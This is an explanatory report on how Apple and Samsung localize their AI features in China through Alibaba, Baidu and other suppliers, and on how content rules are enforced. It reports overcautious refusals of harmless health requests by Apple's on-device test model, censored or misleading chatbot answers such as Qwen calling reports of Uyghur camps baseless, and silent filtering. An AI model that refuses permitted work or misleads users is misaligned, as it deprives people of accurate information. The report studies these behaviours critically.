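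9to5Mac expected weaker privacy in China for a different reason. It wrote that the law permits only Chinese AI models, probably so that the government can monitor their use. The Interim Measures contain no such ban, but privacy is probably still weaker, at least for requests that leave the phone, because Alibaba can read what it receives, whereas Private Cloud Compute is meant to prevent Apple from doing so. The difference from ChatGPT is smaller, because OpenAI also has to read a document to answer questions about it. The main difference there is which government could demand the data.

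### What the Chinese version lacks

The largest gap is Siri AI. Siri on Chinese iPhones gets a new look, accepts typed questions, follows halting speech better and remembers what the user said earlier in the conversation. But it can't use what is on the screen or carry out a task across several apps. The separate Siri app is also missing, according to 凤凰网, which cites MacRumors. Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji are missing as well, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*.

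The Chinese release also lacks the other features that Apple presented in June 2026. Apple lists them on its support page for the international version, including photo tools that extend a picture beyond its edges or shift its perspective, automatic proofreading, and calendar entries that the phone creates from a sentence. Apple says on the same page that new features will stay out of China while it works through regulatory requirements. The Chinese release is roughly Apple Intelligence as it stood before June, although 爱范儿 argues that the models behind the older features have improved a great deal since 2024, especially in Chinese.

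Some features may be missing in China because Apple has no cloud model there. Outside China, Apple sets daily limits on features that rely on its servers, including Siri AI, Image Playground and the new photo editing tools. All of these are missing in China, where Apple has no comparable servers. Automatic proofreading is also missing, but Apple doesn't mention a limit for it, so it probably runs on the phone. Its absence probably has more to do with the time approval takes than with where the model runs.

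Chinese users can make pictures on the phone with Qwen instead of Image Playground. Alibaba supplies the image generation and receives the user's description of the picture.

Siri AI was also missing in the European Union. Apple's *macOS 27*, a page on its 2026 software, states that the company could not ship it there with iOS 27 because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that obliges the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors. Hüber reported in early November that Siri AI was still missing there. So its absence in China is not in itself a sign of censorship or of a ban on foreign models. But iPhone owners in the EU are missing far fewer features. They have the new photo editing tools and the new Image Playground, which Chinese owners lack.

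### The model Apple trained for China

Reuters reported that Apple trained a model specially for China, and PhoneArena relayed the report in August. *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*, the version in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, attributes the report to three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Apple's October announcement supports part of the report, since it describes Apple's own models customized for mainland users. The claim that Alibaba helped with the training is still supported only by the three unnamed sources.

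The custom model and the models now on Chinese iPhones may be the same, but neither company has confirmed this. Reuters could not establish how Apple's model would work alongside Qwen, and according to Hüber, its role was still undisclosed in November. The custom model is more likely to be an on-device model, because that would match both Apple's registration and the announcement. If the sources instead meant a large cloud model, Apple has not yet released it and may be preparing it to replace Qwen or to serve as the basis for Siri AI in China.

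Reuters described the model as a departure from Apple's earlier plan to rely on Chinese partners' models. It gives Apple more control over how the model behaves and when to update it. But Alibaba's support makes the label "Apple's own" less clear-cut, and much depends on what that support consisted of. If Alibaba rented out computing power, Apple could find that elsewhere. If it supplied Chinese training data or knowledge of the regulator's tests, Apple might need its help again for every major new version to keep the model from gradually falling behind.

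The Standard also reports the claim that Apple would be the first foreign company with approval to offer a proprietary AI model in China. Galaxy AI entered the register on the same day, so the claim is true only if Samsung registered its service without a model of its own.

Wang Xiaojie overstated Qwen's role in telling Xinhua that it is the "primary system-level AI backbone" of the iPhone in China. Qwen is system-level, because it is available inside Siri, Writing Tools and the camera functions rather than only in its own app. But it is hard to call it primary when an owner who never switches it on still has translation, photo editing, summaries and rewriting, and it receives nothing until the owner agrees. Wang spoke on the day of the announcement and may not have known how much Apple's own models would do. If most people use AI on their phones mainly for open questions, Qwen could still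 end up doing most of the work they notice, even with a minority of the features. Nobody outside the two companies can count those requests, and the public release has yet to come.

A comparison with Google also counts against Wang's description. Counterpoint Research predicted in July that Qwen's integration would be deeper than Gemini's and probably more visible. It is more visible, since users see Qwen's name and never see Gemini's. But Gemini technology is part of the cloud model that Apple uses for its most advanced features outside China, while Qwen, like ChatGPT, is an optional extra. Even so, Apple has more control over the Gemini technology, because it licenses it and sets the terms on which the servers run, whereas Alibaba operates Qwen itself.

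This division of work could change if Apple brings Siri AI to China. Outside China, Siri AI relies partly on large cloud models, so Apple would have to either host its own cloud model in China or rely much more on Alibaba. The second option could make Wang's description accurate.

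## How Samsung adapts Galaxy AI with Baidu

Apple offers Qwen as an optional addition to its own models. Samsung instead has Baidu do part of the work within Galaxy AI features, often where Galaxy phones abroad use Google. Samsung also appears to run some features on the phone with its own models and has signed up at least two other Chinese developers of large models.

### The partnership with Baidu's cloud division

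Samsung launched the Galaxy S24 in China on 25 January 2024, eight days after unveiling it. According to *Samsung China and Baidu AI Cloud Forge Strategic Partnership*, Xu Yuanmo of Samsung's Greater China business and Baidu vice president Chen Yifan announced Samsung's partnership with Baidu AI Cloud at the Chinese launch. This Baidu division sells computing power and models to other companies. The announcement, which Geospatial World reprinted, also advertises tools that let business customers adapt Baidu's models, so Samsung may use a version of Ernie adjusted to its own apps, though neither company has confirmed this.

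Two Chinese reports from 16 July 2026 describe Baidu's contributions by the time of the Galaxy S26. In *三星端侧模型通过人工智能服务备案百度智能云为合作方*, 黄 (2026) wrote for the STAR Market Daily that Ernie supported Circle to Search and the note assistant, and that Samsung's voice assistant, Bixby, used Baidu's document analysis and AI search. Sina Tech (2026) gave almost the same list in almost the same words. Both cite an unnamed informed person, so they probably share a source, possibly someone close to Baidu. The list agrees with the 2024 announcement where they overlap, but it may leave out work that Baidu's competitors do.

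| Feature | Galaxy phones outside China | Galaxy phones in China |
|---|---|---|
| Circle to Search | Google | Ernie and Baidu's search engine |
| Summaries and translations of notes | Google's Gemini and Samsung's own models | Ernie, at least in part |
| Rewriting messages | Google's Magic Compose, among others | Samsung's keyboard; model unclear |
| Typing in Chinese | Unclear | Baidu contributes; extent unclear |
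| Live translation of calls | On the phone, apparently Samsung's model | Probably the same |
| Questions about documents in Bixby | Unclear | Baidu's document analysis, perhaps with other models |
| Web search in Bixby | Perplexity, since 2026 | Baidu's AI search |

### One search in two countries

Suppose two people, one in Singapore and one in Chengdu, watch the same cooking video on a Galaxy S24. To learn more about a clay teapot in the video, they both hold down the home button and circle the teapot.

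In Singapore, the phone sends the picture of the teapot to Google. Google's software identifies what the picture shows and looks for matching pages in its index, the catalog of web pages Google has already visited. The user might then see an article about Chinese teapots and some shops that sell them.

In Chengdu, the picture goes to Baidu. Deng reported from the 2024 announcement that Ernie interprets it and that the results come from Baidu's search engine. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Integrate Baidu's Ernie AI in Latest Galaxy Phones* calls Baidu's part "backend support", meaning work on servers that the user doesn't see. The results are likely to be mostly in Chinese and to include shops that deliver to Chengdu. Even if Ernie recognizes the teapot, the results may miss a good English article about it, because Baidu can only show pages that are in its index.

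Replacing Google therefore takes a search engine as well as an AI model. Samsung could download an open-weight model that recognizes teapots, but it doesn't have its own search engine. Baidu could supply both, which probably made it an obvious choice for this feature.

The software on the phone probably differs too, since Google developed Circle to Search and also offers it on its own Pixel phones. In the April 2025 edition of Samsung's Chinese manual for the Galaxy S23 Ultra, the local version has a Chinese name that means roughly "circle and search at once". The phone analyzes the selection, then displays information or a list of options. The manual's instructions for the feature don't mention Baidu. The S23 came out before Galaxy AI, so Samsung evidently added the Chinese features to some older phones.

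By June 2026, the Chinese version could also translate text. *推动AI功能普及 三星Galaxy手机全面赋能用户工作与生活* (2026), a promotional article, describes a museum visitor who points the camera at a label and circles the foreign text to read it in Chinese. The article presents this as a Samsung feature and doesn't name a supplier.

Cao reported after the S24's launch that some Chinese consumers worried that its Baidu search features were not as good as Google's. These were first impressions, and Ernie and the search features have had nearly three years to improve. The comparison also matters less to people who cannot easily use Google in China.

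### Notes, typing and phone calls

The note assistant in Samsung's notes app can format, summarize, spell-check or translate a note, and turn a sketch into a finished picture. The app can also convert a recording into text. Baidu said in 2024 that Ernie would help with translation, summaries and the transcription of speech in several languages. Outside China, the S24 used Google's Gemini Nano for tasks on the phone and Gemini Pro for tasks in the cloud.

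Samsung's voice recorder and web browser also summarize and translate in the Chinese version. The July reports mention Ernie by name only for the note assistant and Circle to Search, but Samsung may also use it in the recorder and browser, because the tasks are nearly the same.

Most people type Chinese by spelling the sound of a word in Latin letters, and the keyboard suggests matching characters. The letters "yishi" can stand for 意识 (consciousness) or 仪式 (ceremony), among other words, so the keyboard has to choose based on the rest of the sentence. Language models are good at this. Jie lists Chinese-language input as one area where Samsung and Baidu have worked together. Baidu has relevant experience because it makes its own keyboard app.

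Samsung's keyboard also rewrites messages in another style, checks spelling and grammar, and drafts text on a topic the user enters. Abroad, Google offers a similar tool for rewriting messages, called Magic Compose (Lockheimer, 2024, *The power of Google AI comes to the new Samsung Galaxy S24*). It is unclear whether the keyboard's writing tools in China use Ernie, a Samsung model or both.

The Chinese call assistant can translate a conversation as the two people speak. It can also answer a call with a spoken greeting, show the caller's words as text and read the owner's typed replies aloud. If the owner records a call, the assistant can transcribe it and summarize it afterwards.

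Baidu's part in call translation is hard to determine. Jie names an AI call assistant among the joint projects, and China Daily's report on the S24 launch lists real-time call translation among the phone's AI functions just after describing the Baidu partnership. But Fortune (2024) reported that the international S24 translated calls and texts on the phone itself. Samsung had little reason to give up a translator that already worked without Google and send its customers' conversations to Baidu. Baidu more likely helps with understanding Chinese speech or with other jobs, such as summarizing recorded calls.

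### Bixby

Bixby is the feature that Samsung upgraded in China first. In December 2024, Android Authority's *Galaxy S25 series could mark the global rollout of a China-exclusive Samsung* described a new Bixby, based on a large language model and then available only in China. According to the article, which relied on a leak, the model was Samsung's own.

Samsung showed more of the new Bixby when it launched the Galaxy S25 in China in February 2025. Xiao (2025) reported that users could drag a picture or document into the Bixby window and ask several questions about it in a row. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, interpreted the file. Bixby could also combine apps to carry out a request, such as giving directions to that evening's party. By June 2026, according to Samsung's promotional article, Bixby could summarize several documents at once, draw a mind map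 of their contents and book a taxi.

The July 2026 reports credit Baidu with Bixby's document analysis and AI search, which seems to contradict the leak about Samsung's own model. Both could be right, because an assistant can consist of several models and services. If someone drags a scanned report into Bixby and asks for a summary, one program first turns the columns, tables and footnotes into text in the right order, and a language model then writes the summary. Baidu could do the first step and Samsung the second. Samsung's model could also recognize that a question needs current information and pass it to Baidu's search. This is only a plausible explanation, and Samsung may also have changed the models since 2024.

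Samsung (2026) announced in February that Bixby outside China would search the web through Perplexity, an American AI search company. Samsung therefore relies on another company for Bixby's web search even where Google is available, but uses a different one in China.

### What runs on the phone

Samsung registered Galaxy AI as an on-device service, but the registration doesn't show which features work without a connection. According to the Chinese manual, users of the interpreter, which translates face-to-face conversations, download a language pack for any language that isn't already on the list. This suggests that the translation runs on the phone, because a cloud translator wouldn't need the download. Call translation probably works the same way.

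Galaxy AI's settings also include a switch that blocks online processing, so the phone handles all data itself. Samsung warns that some features need a connection to give better results, but the manual doesn't list which features the switch affects. An owner could find out which features depend on the cloud by turning the switch on and trying each one. Circle to Search would almost certainly stop giving search results. A summary of a short note might still work if the phone has a suitable model.

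A feature that runs on the phone could still use a small model from Baidu or another supplier instead of one from Samsung. Translation is the feature most likely to use Samsung's own models, because the international S24 combined them with Gemini and already translated on the phone. The headline of 黄's report also calls the newly registered service Samsung's on-device model, although headlines often use such terms loosely.

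### Samsung's other Chinese suppliers

Besides Baidu and Meitu, Samsung's partners for the S24 included WPS, a Chinese office suite, which presumably helped with documents. Samsung soon turned to companies whose large models compete directly with Ernie.

In July 2024, Samsung launched the folding Galaxy Z Fold6 and Z Flip6 in China with Doubao, a family of models from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. According to Pandaily's *New Samsung Galaxy Z Series Products Integrate the Doubao Large Model*, ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, supplied the models to improve the assistant and its visual functions.

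Samsung brought in another developer, Zhipu, for the Galaxy S25 in February 2025. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Partners With Samsung to Integrate Agentic GLM into Galaxy S25* (2025) lists the uses of Zhipu's model as voice and video calls, visual understanding, control of phone functions, AI search and text generation. The calls are presumably live conversations with the AI, in which users can show it things through the camera. Zhipu's own assistant was also supposed to start when users searched on the phone.

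Zhipu's role overlaps with Baidu's, which, according to the July 2026 reports, also includes providing AI search and helping Bixby analyze documents. Samsung may use the two companies in different places on the same phone, or it may have reduced Zhipu's role after the S25. It isn't known whether Zhipu or ByteDance still supplies the S26. The July reports don't mention either company, but that is weak evidence that Samsung dropped them, because the reports' source was describing Baidu's work.

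Samsung was open about having several partners. At the S25 launch, Li Dacheng, the head of its Greater China business, said that the company had always worked with leading Chinese companies to build AI for Chinese users. China Daily (2025) reported that Samsung had also joined with China Telecom to offer phone calls and messages by satellite.

With several large-model suppliers, Samsung can compare prices and quality and is less exposed if one of them fails, but it has to make each supplier's model work with Bixby and the other apps. Some functions are easier to switch to a new supplier than others. Ernie, Doubao and Zhipu's model can all summarize a note, but a new supplier for Circle to Search would also need a good search engine.

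### Samsung's design and Apple's

Samsung changes the supplier behind its features, while Apple shows Qwen by name and asks before sending it anything. A Galaxy owner in Chengdu uses the same Circle to Search gesture as one in Singapore and may never notice that Baidu provides the results. This is more convenient and lets Samsung replace a supplier more easily without retraining customers, but it also makes it harder for customers to know which company receives their data. They can turn off online processing for Galaxy AI as a whole, but not for a particular supplier. Farooqui (2026), in *Apple's Siri AI troubles prove Samsung's messy multi-AI strategy was right*, argues that the gaps in Siri AI in China and the European Union vindicate Samsung's use of several suppliers. The argument is more convincing for China, where Bixby can already carry out tasks across apps and Siri cannot. In the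 EU, Apple blames competition law for the delay, which a second AI supplier might not resolve. Samsung's design also means that if Baidu withdrew, Circle to Search would stop working in China until Samsung found a replacement, whereas an iPhone without Qwen would lose only an optional feature.

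## How answers are kept within Chinese content rules

Apple, Samsung and their suppliers are legally responsible in China for what their AI features write. No single technique reliably keeps a language model within the content rules, so developers select the text the model learns from, train it to refuse some questions, and run separate software that checks requests and answers. When the phone maker and the model's supplier are different companies, they have to divide this work.

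### Control through training

A developer can leave websites with forbidden material out of a model's training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites the CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which the Chinese developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources and set stricter rules for collecting web pages. Chinese censors have also removed so much writing about protests from the internet that a model trained on what remains learns little about those protests. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

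Foreign models are trained on some of the same material. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which several versions of the American models GPT and Claude reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

Selecting the training data isn't enough to keep a model's answers within the rules. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that training sets are too large for a developer to remove everything objectionable. A model can also make up a forbidden statement that appears nowhere in its data.

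Developers then train the model further with examples of refusals and preferred answers. This changes the model's parameters, so the effect is the same on a phone as in a data center, even offline. The training isn't fully reliable, because a model may refuse a question in one wording and answer it in another. Only a company that has the parameters can do this training. Alibaba does it for Qwen, Baidu for Ernie, and Apple for its own models, though MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* (2026) relays a report that Alibaba helped develop Apple's model for China. Apple or Samsung could also retrain a downloaded copy of an open-weight Qwen model, but not the Qwen that runs on Alibaba's servers.

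Apple trains its models to refuse some requests outside China too. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, app developers complained that the on-device model in a test version of iOS 27 refused harmless requests about health. They distinguished these refusals from blocks by Apple's guardrail, a separate safety check. One wrote that their journaling app had worked flawlessly on iOS 26. These few complaints are about health, not politics, but they suggest that a new version of a model can change what it refuses without anyone intending it.

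### Control through filters

A content filter is separate from the model. The simplest kind checks text against a list of forbidden words and word combinations. A more advanced filter uses a classifier, a program trained to sort texts by subject, which can recognize a forbidden topic even if no listed word appears.

Filtering the request is easier than filtering the answer. The software receives the whole question and can block it before the model starts, but the answer appears piece by piece. Checking only the complete answer makes the user wait, and if the filter checks while the model is writing, the beginning may already be on the screen. On Alibaba's public Qwen site, Ablove and colleagues sometimes saw a warning replace an answer that was already partly visible. In one test, they asked who the leader of China was. Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping, but the site showed only a warning about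 inappropriate content. The name probably triggered the filter, since the answer contained nothing else to object to.

Services that search the web can also block a request before they start writing an answer. Baidu's chat service sometimes stopped after generating search terms, and sometimes after finding results. This matters for Samsung because Baidu provides web search for Circle to Search and Bixby in China.

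A filter on a phone shares memory and battery power with everything else on the device, so it is probably cruder than a filter in a data center, which can be as large as its operator likes. The operator can also change a data center filter at any time, while a phone has to download each change. That is one reason the Chinese standard requires regular updates. After a sudden scandal, a company can add a name or phrase to a filter much faster than it can retrain a model.

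*Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by the press freedom organization Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes a case from July 2025, when food contaminated with industrial pigments had given hundreds of children lead poisoning. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, asked about the case at the height of the controversy, replied that the government was protecting people's health and had begun to investigate. It gave equally vague answers to follow-up questions about who was responsible. A new instruction or filter could explain these answers, but so could a lack of critical reports for the chatbot to draw on.

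The table shows who can control an answer at each point. Some of the entries are inferences from where each model runs.

| Point of control | Apple's models on the iPhone | Qwen on the iPhone, in the cloud | Ernie on Galaxy phones, in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Apple, perhaps with Alibaba's help | Alibaba | Baidu |
| Training in refusals and preferred answers | Apple, perhaps with Alibaba's help | Alibaba | Baidu |
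| Filter on the request | A Chinese company's software on the phone, reportedly Alibaba's | Alibaba; Apple could also check before sending | Baidu; Samsung could also check before sending |
| Filter on the answer | The same software | Alibaba; Apple could also check before display | Baidu; Samsung could also check before display |
| Updates | Downloads to each phone | Alibaba, at any time | Baidu, at any time |

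Samsung's on-device features need a filter on the phone as well. The filter's supplier isn't publicly known. Baidu is a plausible candidate because the STAR Market Daily named Baidu's cloud division as Samsung's partner when it reported the registration.

### The filter Alibaba is said to have built for Apple

In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building a filter for Apple's own models. The filter would run on iPhones, iPads and Macs, where it would analyze and modify the models to meet government requirements, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report* quotes a social media post by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who called Alibaba "the censorship layer for China, per local laws, on top of Apple's own models".

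The meaning of "modify" is unclear here. Read literally, it would mean that Alibaba changes the parameters of Apple's models, which would require Apple to give Alibaba access to them. AppleInsider understood the report to mean a layer that alters Apple Intelligence's output, which fits Gurman's wording better. Such a layer would leave Apple's models unchanged, and Alibaba could update it without Apple having to retrain them. But it wouldn't be enough for registration if Apple had to meet the Chinese security standard, which requires testing a model's answers before they are filtered. That may be why Apple reportedly also trained a model specifically for China.

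Nearly all the 2025 articles about this filter repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little evidence. Some of the plan has also changed since then. For example, Bloomberg expected Baidu to handle Visual Intelligence, but Baidu now shares that work with Qwen. Apple and Alibaba may also have redesigned the filter.

The privacy text in the iOS 27 test version of August 2026 is better evidence, because it mentions a security mechanism from an unnamed local company. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reports that the phone would download and update this mechanism automatically, and 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认* (2026) gives a similar account. Apple's text doesn't call the mechanism a content filter, but it is hard to think what else a Chinese company would need to supply for models that run entirely on an iPhone. Apple therefore very probably planned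 to use a Chinese filter, though the claim that Alibaba makes it still depends on unnamed sources.

In November 2026, Jie again attributed the filter to industry sources and noted that neither company had publicly explained how it works. It therefore isn't known whether the filter blocks a whole answer or rewrites part of it, whether the user sees a notice, or who decides what goes on the list. It is also unclear how the filter treats text the user supplies. Live translation and proofreading mostly reproduce what people have said or written, and removing a sentence from a translated phone call would be far more intrusive than blocking an answer to a question about history.

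The filter may have been hard to get right. TNW's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* attributes a delay of more than a year in Apple's release to China's content filtering requirements and security evaluation. It gives no source for this and doesn't separate the two causes.

### What tests of the Chinese models have found

To measure Chinese models' answers, Pan and Xu sent the models questions through programming interfaces, while Ablove and colleagues used the public websites as an ordinary visitor would. These methods can produce quite different results. In an early test, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that Qwen gave different answers on Hugging Face than on its platform for Chinese users.

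Pan and Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They tested four Chinese models and five foreign ones, using versions from 2023 and 2025. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and usually also in English. The study included only the 2023 version of Ernie, tested only in Chinese, and did not include Qwen.

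When asked in Chinese, Ernie refused to answer 32% of the time, equivalent to about 46 of the 145 questions. The other Chinese models ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals, and Ernie's were among the shortest.

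Chinese and foreign models differed less clearly in how often they gave false answers. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. About 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers did so, compared with 6% to 10% of the foreign models' answers. The ranges overlap, so a wrong answer from a Chinese model may be an ordinary mistake. But some of the errors are hard to explain that way. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

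Pan and Xu also tried to find out whether the rules or just the training data were responsible. If the data were the main cause, a Chinese model should refuse much less often in English. Language made some difference, but much less than where the developer was based. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank greatly on 30 less sensitive questions, which shouldn't have happened if the Chinese models were simply weaker. These comparisons make deliberate restriction likely but, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, don't prove that regulation caused it.

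In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese services, including those of the two suppliers that matter most here. They put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 240 versions in all, and tried each version five times. They counted only cases in which software outside the model visibly blocked a request or an answer.

Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions (78%) at least once, while Qwen blocked 62 (26%). Qwen's rate was 20% in English and 30% in simplified Chinese. Most of Qwen's blocks came before the model had written anything, and the 33 versions it stopped at this stage were blocked in all five attempts. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Across the five services, only 29 of 349 cases recurred in every attempt, because the model worded its answer differently each time.

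These percentages are not refusal rates and shouldn't be compared with Ernie's 32%. Counting a question as blocked if it fails once in five attempts raises the figures. A filter that stopped answers at random one time in five would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of blocking at least one of five attempts. The researchers also chose questions likely to be blocked, which raises the figures further. But the figures leave out polite refusals and misleading answers from the model itself, which makes them too low in that respect. ByteDance's Doubao, which Samsung has also used, blocked only 14 of the 240 versions, but it didn't necessarily answer the rest freely.

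In 2025, RSF put more than 100 questions on about 30 topics to the public versions of Qwen, Ernie and DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused most often, while Qwen and Ernie tended to give longer answers that were sometimes misleading. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, "baseless speculation". RSF campaigns against censorship and published no rates, so its examples show what the chatbots can produce but not how often they do.

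*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared Chinese and foreign models on questions about political figures and found that Qwen and DeepSeek refused more often when the figure was Chinese. But some of the answers it counted as refusals were cases where the model didn't know the person, not censorship. A study that compares well-known and obscure figures has to allow for this.

Qwen on an iPhone will probably behave more like the public Qwen service than like a downloaded copy, because Alibaba runs it and can apply the same filters. Apple's own models are harder to predict from these studies because nobody has tested them this way. They mostly work on text the user already has, so they should face fewer political questions. Even so, a filter can block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because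 of nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong.

### What the iOS 27.3 beta has shown

No reliable test of politically sensitive questions on the iOS 27.3 beta seems to have appeared by early December 2026. DoNews describes trying the beta's writing tools, camera questions and photo editing, but doesn't report asking any such questions. 凤凰网 lists the beta's features without describing a filter.

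Such a test would be fairly easy. With Qwen switched off, a tester could ask Writing Tools to summarize several news articles, some about sensitive events and some not, and then repeat this on an iPhone with the international version. If Writing Tools refused the sensitive articles only on the Chinese phone, the cause must be Apple's Chinese model or the filter on the phone, since Alibaba's servers would not be involved. Repeating each request would show whether the result was consistent. The tester could then switch Qwen on and ask it about the same articles. Any results would apply only to the software as tested, because the filter can change without a new version of iOS.

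### Whether the phone makers take part in censorship

Critics can object that Apple and Samsung take part in censorship if they build such filters into their phones. 9to5Mac expected Apple to face criticism on human rights grounds because Qwen censors its output to follow government directives. The objection is stronger for filters on Apple's own models, because Apple itself would be restricting what its software writes. Qwen is another company's censored chatbot, and the phone's owner can leave it switched off.

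The usual reply is that companies follow local law wherever they operate. heise online wrote in *Apple Intelligence in China* that Apple would adhere to local laws and that its system would therefore be censored. This is the German site's wording, not a statement from Apple. When RSF asked Alibaba about its chatbot's answers, the company said only that it was working to "explore and build governance capabilities", and Baidu didn't answer.

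Chinese users would hardly gain access to freer AI if Apple and Samsung stopped offering it, because Chinese phone makers have to follow the same rules. But both companies chose to offer these features, and the law leaves them some choice in how they do it. They can decide how broadly to filter and whether to tell users when the filter has blocked something. Qwen's website displays a warning, whereas Doubao's refusals read like ordinary answers and Baidu's service sometimes shows only the first word or two of a reply. Pan and Xu argue that this kind of censorship is hard to notice and does most harm to people who ask because they don't already know the answer.

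MacRumors wrote in 2025 that Alibaba's layer would work without the user knowing. The privacy text in the iOS 27 beta suggests that Apple meant to disclose at least that a security mechanism exists. A notice when the layer blocks something would be much more useful, and nothing in the reports suggests that Chinese law forbids one.

Local law is also a weaker justification for the filter once a phone leaves China. An iPhone bought in mainland China keeps the Chinese version abroad, so it presumably keeps the filter too, even in Canada, where the law doesn't require one. Apple may have tied the version to the phone because that is simpler, or because the regulator insisted, but it has not publicly given a reason.

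## Why the two companies do not use foreign models or only their own

In Singapore, an iPhone can pass a hard question to ChatGPT, and a Galaxy phone can use Google's Gemini. Apple and Samsung can't offer either service in mainland China because the American suppliers don't serve that market and haven't registered their models there. In principle, the two phone makers could instead use only their own models, or download a Chinese model and run it themselves, but they would then have to do a lot of work that Alibaba and Baidu have already done.

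### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allow

In June 2026, OpenAI's published list of countries and territories where companies may connect to its models included Taiwan, Afghanistan and Yemen, but not mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company may block or suspend an account for "accessing or offering access" from a country it doesn't support, so the rule also covers companies that pass the service on to others. OpenAI also blocks customers who use a payment method from such a country.

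Google's list of places where the Gemini API is available excludes mainland China and Hong Kong. Google refers developers in places not on the list to Vertex AI, its platform for business customers. This may be why Google could say in July that its AI services were accessible in Hong Kong, a statement reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Access in Hong Kong wouldn't help with phones in mainland China, because Chinese rules apply to any service for the mainland public, wherever its servers are.

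Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the strictest terms. It already excluded users in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies more than 50% Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. The announcement argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also warns of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

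A clarification of these terms took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the ban also covers any entity incorporated in an unsupported region. Apple registered Apple Intelligence in China through its Shanghai subsidiary, which could not be a customer of Anthropic under this rule. If Apple itself, the American parent company, signed the contract, iPhone owners in China would still be excluded, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply the same regional policy to a customer's users.

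Some Chinese companies use American models by buying them outside China. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation in which both suppliers confirmed that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having alleged links to the Chinese military. The sales are still legal because, as The News International explains, American export controls apply to particular entities and locations rather than to the technology itself. Alibaba and Baidu can therefore buy American AI through Singapore, even though Apple and Samsung can't offer it to their customers in China.

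If Apple used the same route, it would send a question from Shanghai to a server in Singapore, and from there to ChatGPT. OpenAI could suspend Apple's account because Apple would be offering access in a place OpenAI doesn't support. Apple would also soon need a Chinese security assessment for sending so much personal information abroad, and the CAC could still have ChatGPT blocked as an unregistered service. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary avoids these problems as long as it uses the model for its own work outside the mainland.

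OpenAI and Anthropic are also watching more closely for indirect access by Chinese companies. In June 2026 OpenAI cut off users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI told the newspaper that it provides no direct access in China but lets Chinese-owned companies use its products where it can monitor compliance. According to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026), Anthropic stepped up its detection after reports that ByteDance and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Since 20 November, OpenAI has also reviewed outside platforms that connect users directly to its models.

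To offer ChatGPT in China, OpenAI would have to decide to serve the country and also register the model with the CAC, which involves passing Chinese tests and letting assessors inspect records of its training data. News reports often mention only registration. *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026), for example, describes it as the hurdle that has kept ChatGPT and Claude out of China. The OpenAI and Google lists give no reasons for leaving out China, but both companies may stay away partly because they expect registration to be slow or impossible.

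American politics also gives suppliers a reason for caution. InternetUA reports that the Singapore sales strengthened calls in Washington to restrict AI models as it already restricts advanced chips, and that the government had begun limiting access to some of the newest models. A supplier that agreed to answer questions from millions of Chinese iPhones could attract political attention it wants to avoid.

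The country lists matter less for open-weight foreign models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, because a phone maker can download these and run them itself. Almost all the remaining difficulty is in meeting China's requirements. The phone maker would have to retrain the model to pass the Chinese tests, and it would need training records that Google and Meta have no obvious reason to hand over. After retraining, it would have something close to its own model, but with incomplete training records.

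### Using only their own models

In 2024, Apple reportedly considered using only its own models in China. It has come close to doing so for features that run on the phone. Apple could have released those features without Qwen, and most owners would have had a useful, though more limited, product. But Apple lacks a large cloud model in China for open-ended questions and long documents.

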